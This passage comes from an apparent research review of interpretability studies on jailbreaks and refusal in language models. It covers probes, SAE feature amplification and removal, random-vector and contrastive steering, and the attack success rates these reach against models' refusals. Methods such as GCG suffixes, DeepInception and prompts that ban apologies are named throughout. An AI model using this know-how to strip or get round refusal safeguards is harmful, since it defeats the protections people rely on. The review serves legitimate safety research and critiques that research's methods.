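*JailbreakLens* also examines circuits, meaning the attention heads and MLPs behind a behaviour, by measuring how strongly each component directly favours a word such as "Sorry" over one such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7b, the largest contributions came from a few components between layers 21 and 26. DeepInception prompts, which use nested fiction, reduced the main refusal head's contribution to 10% of its level on plain harmful requests. GCG prompts left that contribution almost unchanged but raised the main agreement head's contribution to 98% of its level on safe requests.

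Across five models, jailbreaks that the probe scored as safer also tended to shift these heads further towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. But the two measures overlap by design, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words. Their method also counts only direct contributions to the output, so it almost entirely misses early components that act through later layers. It would tend to pick out late layers even if the decisive step came earlier.

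Both 2024 studies used models that are now old, and later work confirms only some of their findings. The 2025 version of Kirch and colleagues' paper supports the view that attacks differ inside the model, and extends it to newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Kadali and Papalexakis confirm that separation can appear early in many models. Because their prompts are unmatched, their results don't test Zhao and colleagues' finding of a late divergence.

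### Harmfulness or phrasing?

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes for harmful requests respond to harm or to wording. The probes were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the same task.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Finally, they had it paraphrase the harmless versions. The table gives the results for AdvBench, where a harmless version counts as correct if the probe labelled it benign.

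| Model | Original requests | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled at least 73% of the harmless rewrites as harmful until paraphrasing changed the rewrites' structure. Alarming vocabulary also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

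Wang and colleagues' probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. On an unfamiliar harmful dataset, probes from the first, middle and last layers all scored between 23% and 46%. A high score at an early layer may therefore reflect only the words in the prompt.

The training data made the problem worse. The benign examples were ordinary instructions, so training did little to teach the probes that a request phrased like the harmful ones could be harmless. The paired requests in He et al. largely avoid this, and their probes still approached 99%. But a probe can still distinguish a request about stealing data from one about protecting it by the verb alone.

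The jailbreak results from He and colleagues have a different weakness, because a probe may label a jailbreak prompt as safe just because the prompt is unlike its training data, even if the model wasn't misled. Wang and colleagues' probes often labelled harmful requests from an unfamiliar dataset as benign, although the language models classified at least 96% of harmful requests correctly when asked directly.

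Wang and colleagues tested plain requests, so their results don't show how much a jailbreak template contributes. One way to find out is to keep the template fixed. Kirch and colleagues do this in their tests on unseen attacks, where all the prompts in each test use the same format, but that format is also new to the probe. Training and testing on different requests within one format would separate the effect of fixing the template from the effect of an unfamiliar format. For Kadali and Papalexakis' comparison, the equivalent control would be harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, matched for length.

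### Readable layers and effective layers

Even a probe that detects the right thing shows only where information is available, not whether changing that layer alters the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' own results show how much the two can differ. They edited the weights of Mistral 7B, one layer at a time, to make its last layers favour refusals. The table shows how often four attacks still succeeded.

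| Edited layer (of 32) | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% |

Jailbreak and refused prompts differed most in the late layers, but editing a late layer helped the defense least, perhaps because few layers follow it. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only one layer from each part of the model, and the best layer for a permanent defensive edit may not be the best for an attack on activations.

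Kadali and Papalexakis used their classifier to find the layers where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak, then skipped those layers in a Llama 3.1 8B model with its refusal behaviour removed. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 benign prompts. However, they counted garbled replies to jailbreaks as successful defences, and they don't report skipping the same number of other layers for comparison. They also say that being able to tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones at a layer doesn't show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

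The same gap appears between directions within one layer. Kirch and colleagues' linear probe predicted jailbreak success on Gemma better than their nonlinear one, but edits based on it raised the ASR only from 17% to 26%, while edits based on the nonlinear probe raised it to 74%. They take this as evidence that the features behind jailbreaks are nonlinear. However, the linear edit added the same vector to every prompt, while the nonlinear edit was calculated separately for each, which could explain part of its advantage.

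*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why a good linear probe can be a poor steering vector. For one standard kind of linear probe, the weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ describes how much activations vary within each class. Take two uncorrelated components. The classes differ by 2 on the first, which has a variance of 4, and by 0.2 on the second, which has a variance of 0.01. The probe's weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. The second component therefore contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4 to the gap between the classes' average scores and the first only 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the classes differ ten times as much on the first. Steering along w would move the second component 40 times as far as the first, and the first may be the one that affects the reply.

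*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. This restriction substantially improved steering, especially in early and middle layers, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently used some predictive information that had little effect on the model's behaviour.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap between layers outside jailbreaking. In the multimodal models it studied, steering generally worked best at an earlier layer than the one where probes were most accurate. The paper proposes that an edit is effective only if the information is already present and enough layers remain to amplify the change. One model, MiniCPM, was an exception, since steering worked best in its late layers even though the information appeared early.

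Editing an earlier layer also leaves more layers that can undo the edit, as with Winninger and colleagues' suffixes that targeted a single early layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer with a probe's weights had an effect that faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, but when a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

The best layers for probing and steering sometimes coincide. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. In one, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, the best layers for probing and steering were the same, and steering layers 8 to 10 changed the output by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. The paper suggests that the models' different training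 objectives explain the difference. If so, how well probe accuracy predicts the best layers to steer may depend on how a model was trained.

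## Experiments that amplify or remove SAE features layer by layer

Probes can't show whether a layer affects refusal, so researchers also edit SAE features and examine the model's replies. They amplify a feature by raising its value in the encoded activation, or remove it by setting that value to zero. In the widest sweep of this kind, the effects were largest in the second half of a small Google model's layers. However, any increase in harmfulness counted as a success, and the model was probably a version with no refusal training. Experiments that remove features have better controls but edit many layers at once, so they reveal less about any single layer.

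### Strengthening refusal at one layer

The earliest of these experiments aimed to make models refuse more. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They chose that layer because the SAE's training error was far lower there than at other layers, which isn't evidence about the layer's role in refusal.

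They gave the model one harmful request, listed the features active during its refusal, and found several that increased refusals of other harmful prompts when amplified. The table shows the results of amplifying the most effective one at two strengths. WildGuard is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Weaker | Stronger |
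|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with the feature made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. Without steering, the refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The gap was 50 points at the weaker setting and 28 at the stronger, so steering didn't make the model better at telling the two apart.

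Refusals don't explain the loss of accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the replies to the benchmark questions. When they amplified a feature that makes the model discuss philosophy, accuracy could fall even further. The damage seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. The main text doesn't report whether amplifying the philosophy feature also changed the refusal rate, which would have shown how specific the refusal feature's effect was.

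A written instruction to consider safety reduced the average ASR from 56% to 29% on attacks that build up over several turns, compared with 33% for the stronger steering. The instruction barely affected the benchmark scores. An initial test of steering on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rising from 60% to 80% and MMLU accuracy falling from 68% to 59%.

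### Amplifying features at all 26 layers

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make replies more harmful and compared every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took 265 prompts from BeaverTails, each belonging to only one of 14 harm categories, with up to 20 prompts per category. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, extracted harmful words and phrases from the unsafe reply that comes with each prompt, and a separate tool turned each word or phrase into a direction in activation space. They counted a prompt token as harm-related if its activation at layer 20 pointed towards any of these directions.

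That is a low threshold, because any positive similarity was enough. A random vector has a 50% chance of positive similarity with a given direction, so 97% of random vectors would match at least one of five unrelated directions. Real activations aren't random, but many ordinary words in the prompts may still have counted as harm-related.

Das and colleagues then grouped the SAE features in three ways:

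- The cluster strategy sorts the features at each layer by how similarly they activate across all the harm-related tokens, then uses the clusters that contain certain starting features.
- The linkage strategy starts from the features most active on the single most harm-related token. It adds only features closely associated with them across all the harm-related tokens, and often finds no usable group.
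- The single-token strategy has the same starting point but compares features by their activations on that one token alone.

The experiments amplified a few features from each group, one layer at a time, and Grok scored the replies from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). Across all layers and strategies, 17.4% of the 10,306 steered replies scored higher than the unsteered reply to the same prompt. The increases were concentrated in layers 14 to 25, which run from 56% of the way through the model to the end. Prompts about violence were among the easiest to steer.

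The cluster and single-token strategies were about equally effective, and Das and colleagues conclude that one harmful token is enough to find the responsible features. As they describe it, the cluster strategy picks starting features at layer 20 and looks up the same feature numbers at every other layer. This is puzzling because each layer has its own SAE, so feature 500 at layer 20 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 10. Unless the code differs from the description, the starting features at the other 25 layers are arbitrary. The final choice still depends on the prompt, because the strategy then amplifies the most active features in each cluster, but the strategy's success suggests that the exact starting point may matter little.

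### How firm is the layer pattern?

Das and colleagues think early layers are harder to steer because they mainly represent words and grammar, while later layers represent meaning relevant to the request. The strength of the edits could also contribute, but the paper doesn't report it relative to the typical activation length at each layer. If the raw strength was the same at every layer, the early layers received relatively stronger edits. Late edits would then have had more effect despite being relatively weaker, but the early edits may have garbled the replies, and garbled replies would tend to be scored as harmless.

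The layer charts also show the number of prompts whose scores increased, not the share. A layer had more chances to produce an increase if more prompts had a usable group of features there.

One category, non-violent unethical behaviour, departed from the pattern. With the single-token strategy, its prompts had a sharp peak at layer 7, then weaker effects until layer 17. This peak is in one of 1,092 combinations (14 categories × 26 layers × 3 strategies). If each combination had 20 prompts, and each prompt had a 17.4% chance of an increase, the average combination would have 3.5 increases, but about one would have 10 or more by chance. An isolated peak is therefore weak evidence that this kind of request depends on an early layer.

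Das and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B-IT, a larger model with instruction training, steering only layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. Layers 9 and 20 had somewhat more effect than layer 31, even though layer 31 is 76% of the way through the model, within the range that worked best in the 2B model. But the effects were tiny. The highest count they report for the cluster strategy on the original prompts was two, and the linkage strategy worked better on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. The layers differed by only one or two prompts, which is too little to rank them.

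### What a higher score means

The 17.4% success rate includes increases from 1 to 2, which few people would call jailbreaks. Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure, in which 3.7% of the replies that scored 1 without steering rose to 5 and another 1.1% rose to 4. Even if all 10,306 comparisons had started at 1, that 4.8% would be about 495 replies, so at most 28% of the 1,798 increases went from harmless to clearly harmful.

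Some increases may not be due to steering at all. If the model chooses its words partly at random, two unsteered replies to the same prompt can get different scores. Suppose that 80% of a model's replies to each prompt score 1 and the other 20% score 3. The second of two replies would then score higher than the first

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

of the time, with no steering involved. It would score lower equally often, so the number of decreases would help to separate noise from a real effect, but Das and colleagues don't report it. Noise of this kind wouldn't by itself explain why increases were concentrated in later layers.

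Das and colleagues also ran a control with harmless prompts. Grok rewrote each request into a benign version, and they amplified the same features as before. Scores rose in 6.0% of 10,307 replies, about a third of the rate for the original prompts. They infer that the features are largely specific to the harmful prompt. A simpler explanation is that a benign request gives the model little harmful material to provide, however well the edit works. A better test would be to amplify the features found with one harmful request while the model answers a different harmful request.

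There is no test with randomly chosen features, so it's unclear whether the selected features matter or whether any intervention of similar size would work as well. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with random vectors make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

Das and colleagues also compared feature steering with a suffix attack adapted from GCG, which adds three tokens to each prompt to disturb the SAE features at layer 16. The suffix attack produced 26 top-scoring replies from 265 prompts (9.8%), while feature steering produced 17. They point out that many prompts had no usable feature group, so the 17 came from fewer prompts. But they took the best of the three strategies in each category, which inflates the steering total.

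The 17 is also hard to reconcile with their other results. If even half of the 10,306 steered replies started at 1, a 3.7% rate of reaching 5 would mean about 190 top scores. The 17 must count something narrower, but they don't explain what. They also don't report how many replies scored 5 with no attack, so it's unclear how many of the 26 or the 17 resulted from an attack. In the violence category, where two of the strategies covered all 20 prompts, steering led by five top scores to two, a difference that could easily be chance.

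### Was there a refusal to overcome?

Google released Gemma 2 2B in a base version, which only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which also learned to refuse harmful requests. Das and colleagues say they moved the model from refusal to compliance, but they seem to have steered the base version. They call the model Gemma-2-2B throughout, use the suffix "IT" for the tuned 9B model, and say they applied directions made for an instruction-tuned model to the base one. They also report that the model tended to repeat itself or continue the prompt when they asked it to extract words, which is typical of a base model.

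A low starting score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate refusal, since a base model's reply can score 1 because it wandered off the subject. An edit that keeps the text on the subject would then raise the score without overcoming any refusal. Steering hardly affected the 9B-IT model, which did have refusal training. That fits this explanation, but the 9B model is also larger, and Das and colleagues tested only three of its layers. Their results are therefore better evidence about where features affect the content of a continuation than about where refusal arises in the model.

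### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that refuse harmful requests. For each request, they found a small set of features that contributed to the refusal and made their activations negative. This reduced refusals nearly as much as erasing the refusal direction, and modestly lowered performance on most general benchmarks.

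They then compared the feature sets for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Suppressing these shared features ended refusals more often than suppressing the features specific to a category, even for requests in that category. The researchers concluded that the shared features are closely tied to refusal itself, while the others represent particular kinds of harm.

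Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Editing a harm feature can therefore stop a refusal by weakening refusal features in later layers. This may be one reason why several layers can all look important.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds candidate features more simply, ranking them by how much more often they are active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless requests that it answered. Those two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the ranking alone can't separate harmfulness features from refusal features. The paper therefore also tests the effects of editing them.

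Wording can also weaken the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with blunt rewrites of the same requests. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active. An edit therefore has more refusal activity to suppress on some prompts than on others.

### Removing features until refusal ends

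The same group (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) extended this work in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They searched for sets of features whose removal ends a refusal, using 861 harmful requests and the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. They started with features closely aligned with the refusal direction, discarded those that didn't seem to matter, and then added features that appeared to interact with those that remained.

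| | Gemma 2 2B-IT | Llama 3.1 8B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the best refusal direction | 16 of 26 | 13 of 32 |
| ASR, initial sets | 33% | 70% |
| Distinct features, initial sets | 2,538 | 110 |
| ASR, extended sets | 31% | 57% |
| Distinct features, extended sets | 2,702 | 556 |

The paper reports an ASR of 4 for Gemma and 71 for Llama before any features were removed. These are presumably numbers of requests, equal to 0.5% and 8%.

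The layers in the table are where Prakash and colleagues measured the refusal direction. The features they removed came from many layers, so the results don't show that layer 16 or 13 is the best place for an edit. The best layer for the refusal direction also differs between studies. Yeo and colleagues used the same basic method on the same two models but chose layers 15 and 11. Numbering layers from 0 in one study and from 1 in the other could explain a difference of one layer, but not the difference of two in Llama. The choice probably depends on the prompts or on how the researchers scored each layer.

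The ASR also differs from the success rate of a fixed edit because the search looked for a working set for each request separately. The 70% is the share of requests for which it found one, and a set that ends the refusal of one request may have no effect on another.

In Llama, 110 features were enough for about 603 requests, whereas 2,538 features covered only about 284 in Gemma. This difference does not establish that Llama's refusals depend on a small common pool of features while Gemma's vary from prompt to prompt, because the search considered far fewer features per layer in Llama, where removing more made the replies degenerate. Judging by that limit, Llama's whole starting pool may have contained only about 110 features. The number would then reflect how the researchers set up the search rather than how many features refusal requires.

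As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active on each request. This ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma. The gap between the selected and random features is large enough to show that the selected ones have some special connection to refusal. The comparison still somewhat favours the selected features, because the search could try many combinations on each request. The random features may also have been less active, which would make removing them a smaller edit.

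The selected features do other work too. On ordinary text from a collection called The Pile, removing them from Llama raised the average prediction loss from 2.46 to 3.35. That means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of

e^(3.35 − 2.46) ≈ 2.4

Erasing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. Prakash and colleagues call the loss after removing features "slightly higher". That is fair for Gemma, where the loss rose from 3.40 to 3.55, but not for Llama.

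### Do refusals have backups?

In these sets, 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active ones, successes fell from about 603 to 372 in Llama and from about 284 to 103 in Gemma.

They explain this as a "hydra effect". When an edit removes the active features, dormant ones switch on and keep the model refusing, so an attacker has to remove both. If that is right, an experimenter who removes one important feature and sees no change could wrongly conclude that it plays no part in refusal.

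Removing the active features in Llama caused 74% of the dormant ones to activate on the tokens that structure the conversation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. This confirms that dormant features can switch on, but their activation on the opening marker can't depend on what the prompt asks. These models process text from left to right, so nothing later can affect activations at the first token, and that token is the same in every prompt. The same edit applied to a request for a recipe would switch on the same features there in the same way.

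The change at that token is therefore hard to interpret as the model restoring its refusal of a particular request. Removing features may instead disturb the opening marker, which every later token can attend to. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and it comes before any harmful content.

The evidence from Gemma is more convincing. Its dormant features activated at a range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity at the opening marker. Amplifying them also changed the replies to harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called it potentially harmful at a low strength, and called it illegal and refused to answer at a higher one. At still higher strengths, many replies became garbled. Llama's replies never became clear refusals, although some repeated the word "no".

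If two groups of features act as backups for each other, removing only one should leave the refusal intact. In Llama, Prakash and colleagues removed only the features that they had added in the last stage of their search, and this ended refusal in 330 of 372 cases. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the initial sets, on average, and made the rest 81% less active. These results look more like a chain in which later features depend on earlier ones, similar to Yeo and colleagues' link from harm to refusal, than a set of backups. In Gemma, removing only the added features ended refusal in eight cases, or 3%. Backups could explain that, but so could added features that have little to do with refusal.

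### Features with unrelated labels

Some of the features that raised harmfulness scores in Das and colleagues' experiment have labels with no obvious connection to harm. The score for a prompt about self-harm rose from 1 to 5 after they amplified features labelled as relating to physical appearance, urban development and betrayal between characters. They also describe features labelled as relating to weather, programming and mathematical symbols as highly effective for financial crime, but don't give scores. They say that most of the features they examined by hand show a link to the category of harm, but it's difficult to see one in these examples.

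The labels may be a poor guide to what steering does, as O'Brien and colleagues warn. For much the same reason, Yeo and colleagues tested features by intervention before looking at their labels. The features may also have nothing to do with harm, and the perturbation itself may have changed the reply. Das and colleagues examined only a few successful cases out of thousands of attempts, and without random features for comparison, their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

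Prakash and colleagues also found features with odd labels, and their random control makes these harder to dismiss. Of the 110 Llama features, 26 had labels about punctuation or programming, 14 had labels about violence, safety or sexual themes, and 59 fitted no clear group. If some of the features help with punctuation and grammar, that would explain why removing the sets made Llama so much worse at predicting ordinary text.

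Knowing which prompts activate a feature isn't enough to determine its role. Prakash and colleagues assigned features to five kinds of harm according to the prompts that activated them, then asked three people to do the same using the features' labels and example texts. The two sets of assignments matched only 13% of the time. Of 23 randomly chosen features that were active on at least one kind of harm, 15 were active on all five.

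A feature that is active in nearly every refusal may not cause the behavior its label suggests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a feature associated with apologies was active in 97% of refusals, but amplifying it never made a reply open with an apology. The refusals appear to concern questions beyond the model's knowledge, not harmful requests.

The features depend on the SAE. Prakash and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Another SAE for the same layer could therefore yield different effective features, with different labels, even though the model's refusals were the same.

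## Random directions and harmless features as controls

To show that a feature's meaning matters, an experiment has to compare changing that feature with a change of the same size that means something else or nothing. Das and colleagues ran no such comparison, so their harm-related features may have worked only because they disturbed the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested that possibility and found that random vectors and arbitrary SAE features both overcome some refusals, at similar and fairly low rates. Directions that researchers build from refusals can overcome many more. It is less clear whether arbitrary features work by acting on those same directions.

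### What a random push does

Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every prompt and reply token except the special tokens that mark the conversation's structure. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an unsteered model gives the same reply every time, and any change in the reply comes from the added vector. This isn't certain in Das and colleagues' experiment.

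These edits are large. Their strengths ranged from half to twice the average activation length at the layer. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, because the typical cosine similarity between them is only

1/√4096 ≈ 0.016

Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the activation rotates the activation by 45 degrees. The success rate of random steering rose with steering strength and then fell as the replies became incoherent, because the judge counts incoherent replies as safe. Random steering therefore works only when it is strong enough to disturb the refusal but weak enough to keep the text coherent.

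On Llama 3.1 8B, random steering worked best at layer 16 of 32 and much less well at late layers. An earlier version of the paper reported a peak at layer 15 for the closely related Llama 3 8B. The layer sweep is better evidence about layers than Shu and colleagues or Das and colleagues provide, because it set the steering strength to a fixed multiple of the activation length at each layer. But it used a single harmful request, and other requests may have a different best layer.

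Korznikov and colleagues suggest that middle layers are vulnerable because the model forms its refusal there. But a random vector isn't aimed at refusal, so the peak could instead mark the depth where any large disturbance changes the reply most without garbling it. Late edits may garble the text more directly, so reporting refusals and incoherent replies separately for each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

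### Do SAE features beat random vectors?

On the same single request, layer and strength, SAE features succeeded more often than random vectors by 1 to 4 percentage points. Each rate comes from 1,000 vectors. If both rates are near 5%, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a 1-point gap could be chance, but a 4-point gap almost certainly isn't. The comparison is fair for that request but doesn't show whether SAE features do better on others.

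Over all 100 requests in JailbreakBench, the advantage disappeared. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Random vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 16 | 19 |
| Average ASR | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Vectors that broke five or more requests | 387 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |

The two kinds of vector were applied at different layers, so their equal averages don't show that SAE features are no better than noise. Random steering worked best at layer 16, at least on the one request in the sweep. If random vectors had averaged only 3% at layer 19, SAE features would have been about 1.5 times as effective at the same layer. Random vectors could also have done better than SAE features there. Goodfire's SAE restricted the features to layer 19, but Korznikov and colleagues could have tested the random vectors at that layer too.

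The results do support the more limited conclusion that choosing a feature from an SAE, even one with a harmless label, gives no protection against breaking refusals. The most effective features had labels about ordinary commercial and technical subjects, so a reader could not have identified them as dangerous from their labels.

Even if SAE features outperform random directions at the same layer, that wouldn't prove that their meaning matters. An SAE learns directions the model's activations often take, and later layers may respond more strongly to those than to a random direction the model never uses. A random vector controls for the size of an edit, but another SAE feature is a better control for meaning. Korznikov and colleagues' 1,000 sampled features give a rough idea of what such a control would show. An experimenter who claims that a feature weakens refusal because it represents harm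 should show that it does so more often than unrelated features from the same SAE at the same strength.

Prakash and colleagues removed other features as a control, which ended no refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't contradict the results here, because removing a feature can take away only what it contributed, while Korznikov and colleagues added vectors comparable in length to the whole activation.

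### Which requests gave way

The successes behind the 4.6% average for SAE features were spread across many features and requests. Of the 1,000 features, 817 jailbroke the model on at least one of the 100 requests, and the most effective feature did so on 35. Success rates by category of harm ranged from 0.1% to 13%.

The features clearly differ in how well they work. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance on every request, the share of features that broke nothing would be

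0.954^100 ≈ 0.9%

or about nine features, while the actual number was 183. The best of 1,000 equally good features would break about 12 or 13 requests by luck, far fewer than 35. Differences between requests can't explain this. If some requests were easy and others hard but all the features were equally good, even fewer features would break nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues give two different counts of the features that broke five or more requests. The text of the February 2026 revision gives 353, and a figure caption gives 668. The earlier version gives 668 in both places, along with a higher average ASR of 11% and a best feature that broke 49 requests, so the caption is probably left over from that version. The totals also suggest that 353 is correct. An average ASR of 4.6% over 100,000 attempts means 4,600 successes. If 668 features had each broken five or more requests, and another 149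 had broken at least one, those 668 would have averaged fewer than seven successes. That is possible but unlikely, because the seven features listed in the appendix broke between 25 and 35 requests each.

The earlier version's higher rates also show how much the results depend on the set-up. That version reported a rate of 17% for random vectors on Llama 3 8B, almost four times the revised figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The model, layer and strength all differ between the two results, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

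Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features that work on one kind of request also work on others. They took every feature that broke at least one request in a category and measured its success rate in another category. This rate was often barely higher than the rate for all features. They conclude that dangerous features generalise poorly and that screening for them would require testing a vast number of requests.

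The measure makes generalisation look worse than it is. Take an easy category with ten requests and a 13% success rate. Even if all features were equally good, a feature would have a

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%

chance of breaking at least one of them, so knowing that it did so reveals little about it. In a category with a 0.1% rate the chance is only 1%, and a success there is much stronger evidence of an effective feature. This fits the one pattern that Korznikov and colleagues noticed, which is that features that broke hard categories did slightly better on easy ones. Ranking features by their success on half of the requests and testing them on the other half would be more informative. Combining directions also raised success on unseen requests, so the effective ones probably have something in common.

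The judge's errors affect these counts more than the average. For each of the 100 requests, at least one random vector made Llama 3.1 8B produce a reply that the judge labelled harmful. Korznikov and colleagues checked one such reply per request, and human raters disagreed with six of the labels. If the judge made errors at the same rate on the SAE replies, about 276 of the 4,600 successes would be false. That would lower the average only from 4.6% to 4.3%, but a feature's single success might be a labelling mistake, and so might much of a category's 0.1%, which is about ten replies in 10,000.

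### Do harmful features oppose the refusal direction?

The simplest explanation for these successes is that an effective vector happens to push activations away from refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a single direction was enough to stop models from refusing, so adding a vector that points against that direction might also stop them.

Korznikov and colleagues compared their 30 most effective SAE features with the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, close to the 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in a space of this size. Of the seven features they list individually, four point very slightly along the refusal direction and three against it. They conclude that the features must interfere with refusal in a more complex way.

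However, the test covers only features that worked. If the ineffective features pointed slightly towards refusal, overlap could still help predict success, and comparing the 30 best features with the 30 worst would show this. The test also compares directions only at the edited layer. A vector can be perpendicular to refusal at layer 19 and still reduce it by layer 25, because the layers in between transform their input.

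Normalisation alone could produce such an effect. Suppose that an activation has length 1 and that 0.3 of it lies along the refusal direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 leaves the refusal component at 0.3 but raises the total length to √2. When the next layer scales the activation back to its usual length, the refusal component becomes

0.3 / √2 ≈ 0.21

a fall of 29%. A perpendicular vector twice as long would cut it by 55%. The same scaling weakens everything else in the activation, including the content of the request, which would explain why stronger edits also garble the reply. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure the refusal component after steering, so whether this happens is an open question.

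### Steering vectors that do overlap

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reached a different result with another kind of vector, built by contrastive activation addition. This method takes multiple-choice questions about a trait such as sycophancy and subtracts the average activation for one answer from the average for the opposite answer. The researchers built vectors for nine traits, none of which was refusal, in six models. They steered each model at a single layer, between about 45% and 77% of the way through the model.

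Steering raised the ASR on JailbreakBench by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came when Li and colleagues combined steering with two simple attack prompts, one telling the model to begin with an agreeable sentence and the other banning apologies and disclaimers. On plain requests, most changes were smaller than 15 points.

Vectors tended to raise the attack success rate (ASR) when they pointed against the refusal direction and to lower it when they pointed along that direction. The table gives the correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on the ASR. The last column shows how much the average effect shrank when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector before steering.

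| Model | Plain requests | Agreeable opening | No apologies | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 | 19% |

The one exception, Qwen2.5 3B with the agreeable opening, is a weak counterexample. Steering changed its ASR by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was almost no effect for the overlap to predict.

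This overlap also matched the vectors' effects on harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed against the refusal direction reduced false refusals, and one that pointed along it increased them sharply. The vectors therefore seem to change how readily a model refuses in general.

But the correlations are much stronger than the effect of removing the overlap. If the refusal component caused most of the change in ASR, removing it should have eliminated most of that change, but it eliminated a quarter at most. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, so the trimmed vector can still affect the others, or later layers may recreate the component. A third possibility is that the overlap is partly a marker for another cause. A vector towards sycophancy might point against refusal and also make the model more agreeable in some other way.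 The overlap would then predict ASR well even if the other effect caused most of the change.

A reduction of about 20% may still be impressive for such a small change to the vector. If a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.3, removing the overlap leaves

√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 95%

of its length. Li and colleagues could have tested this by removing an equally large component in some other direction. They don't report that control, nor do they report steering with random vectors, so it's unclear how much of the remaining effect any vector of the same length would have produced.

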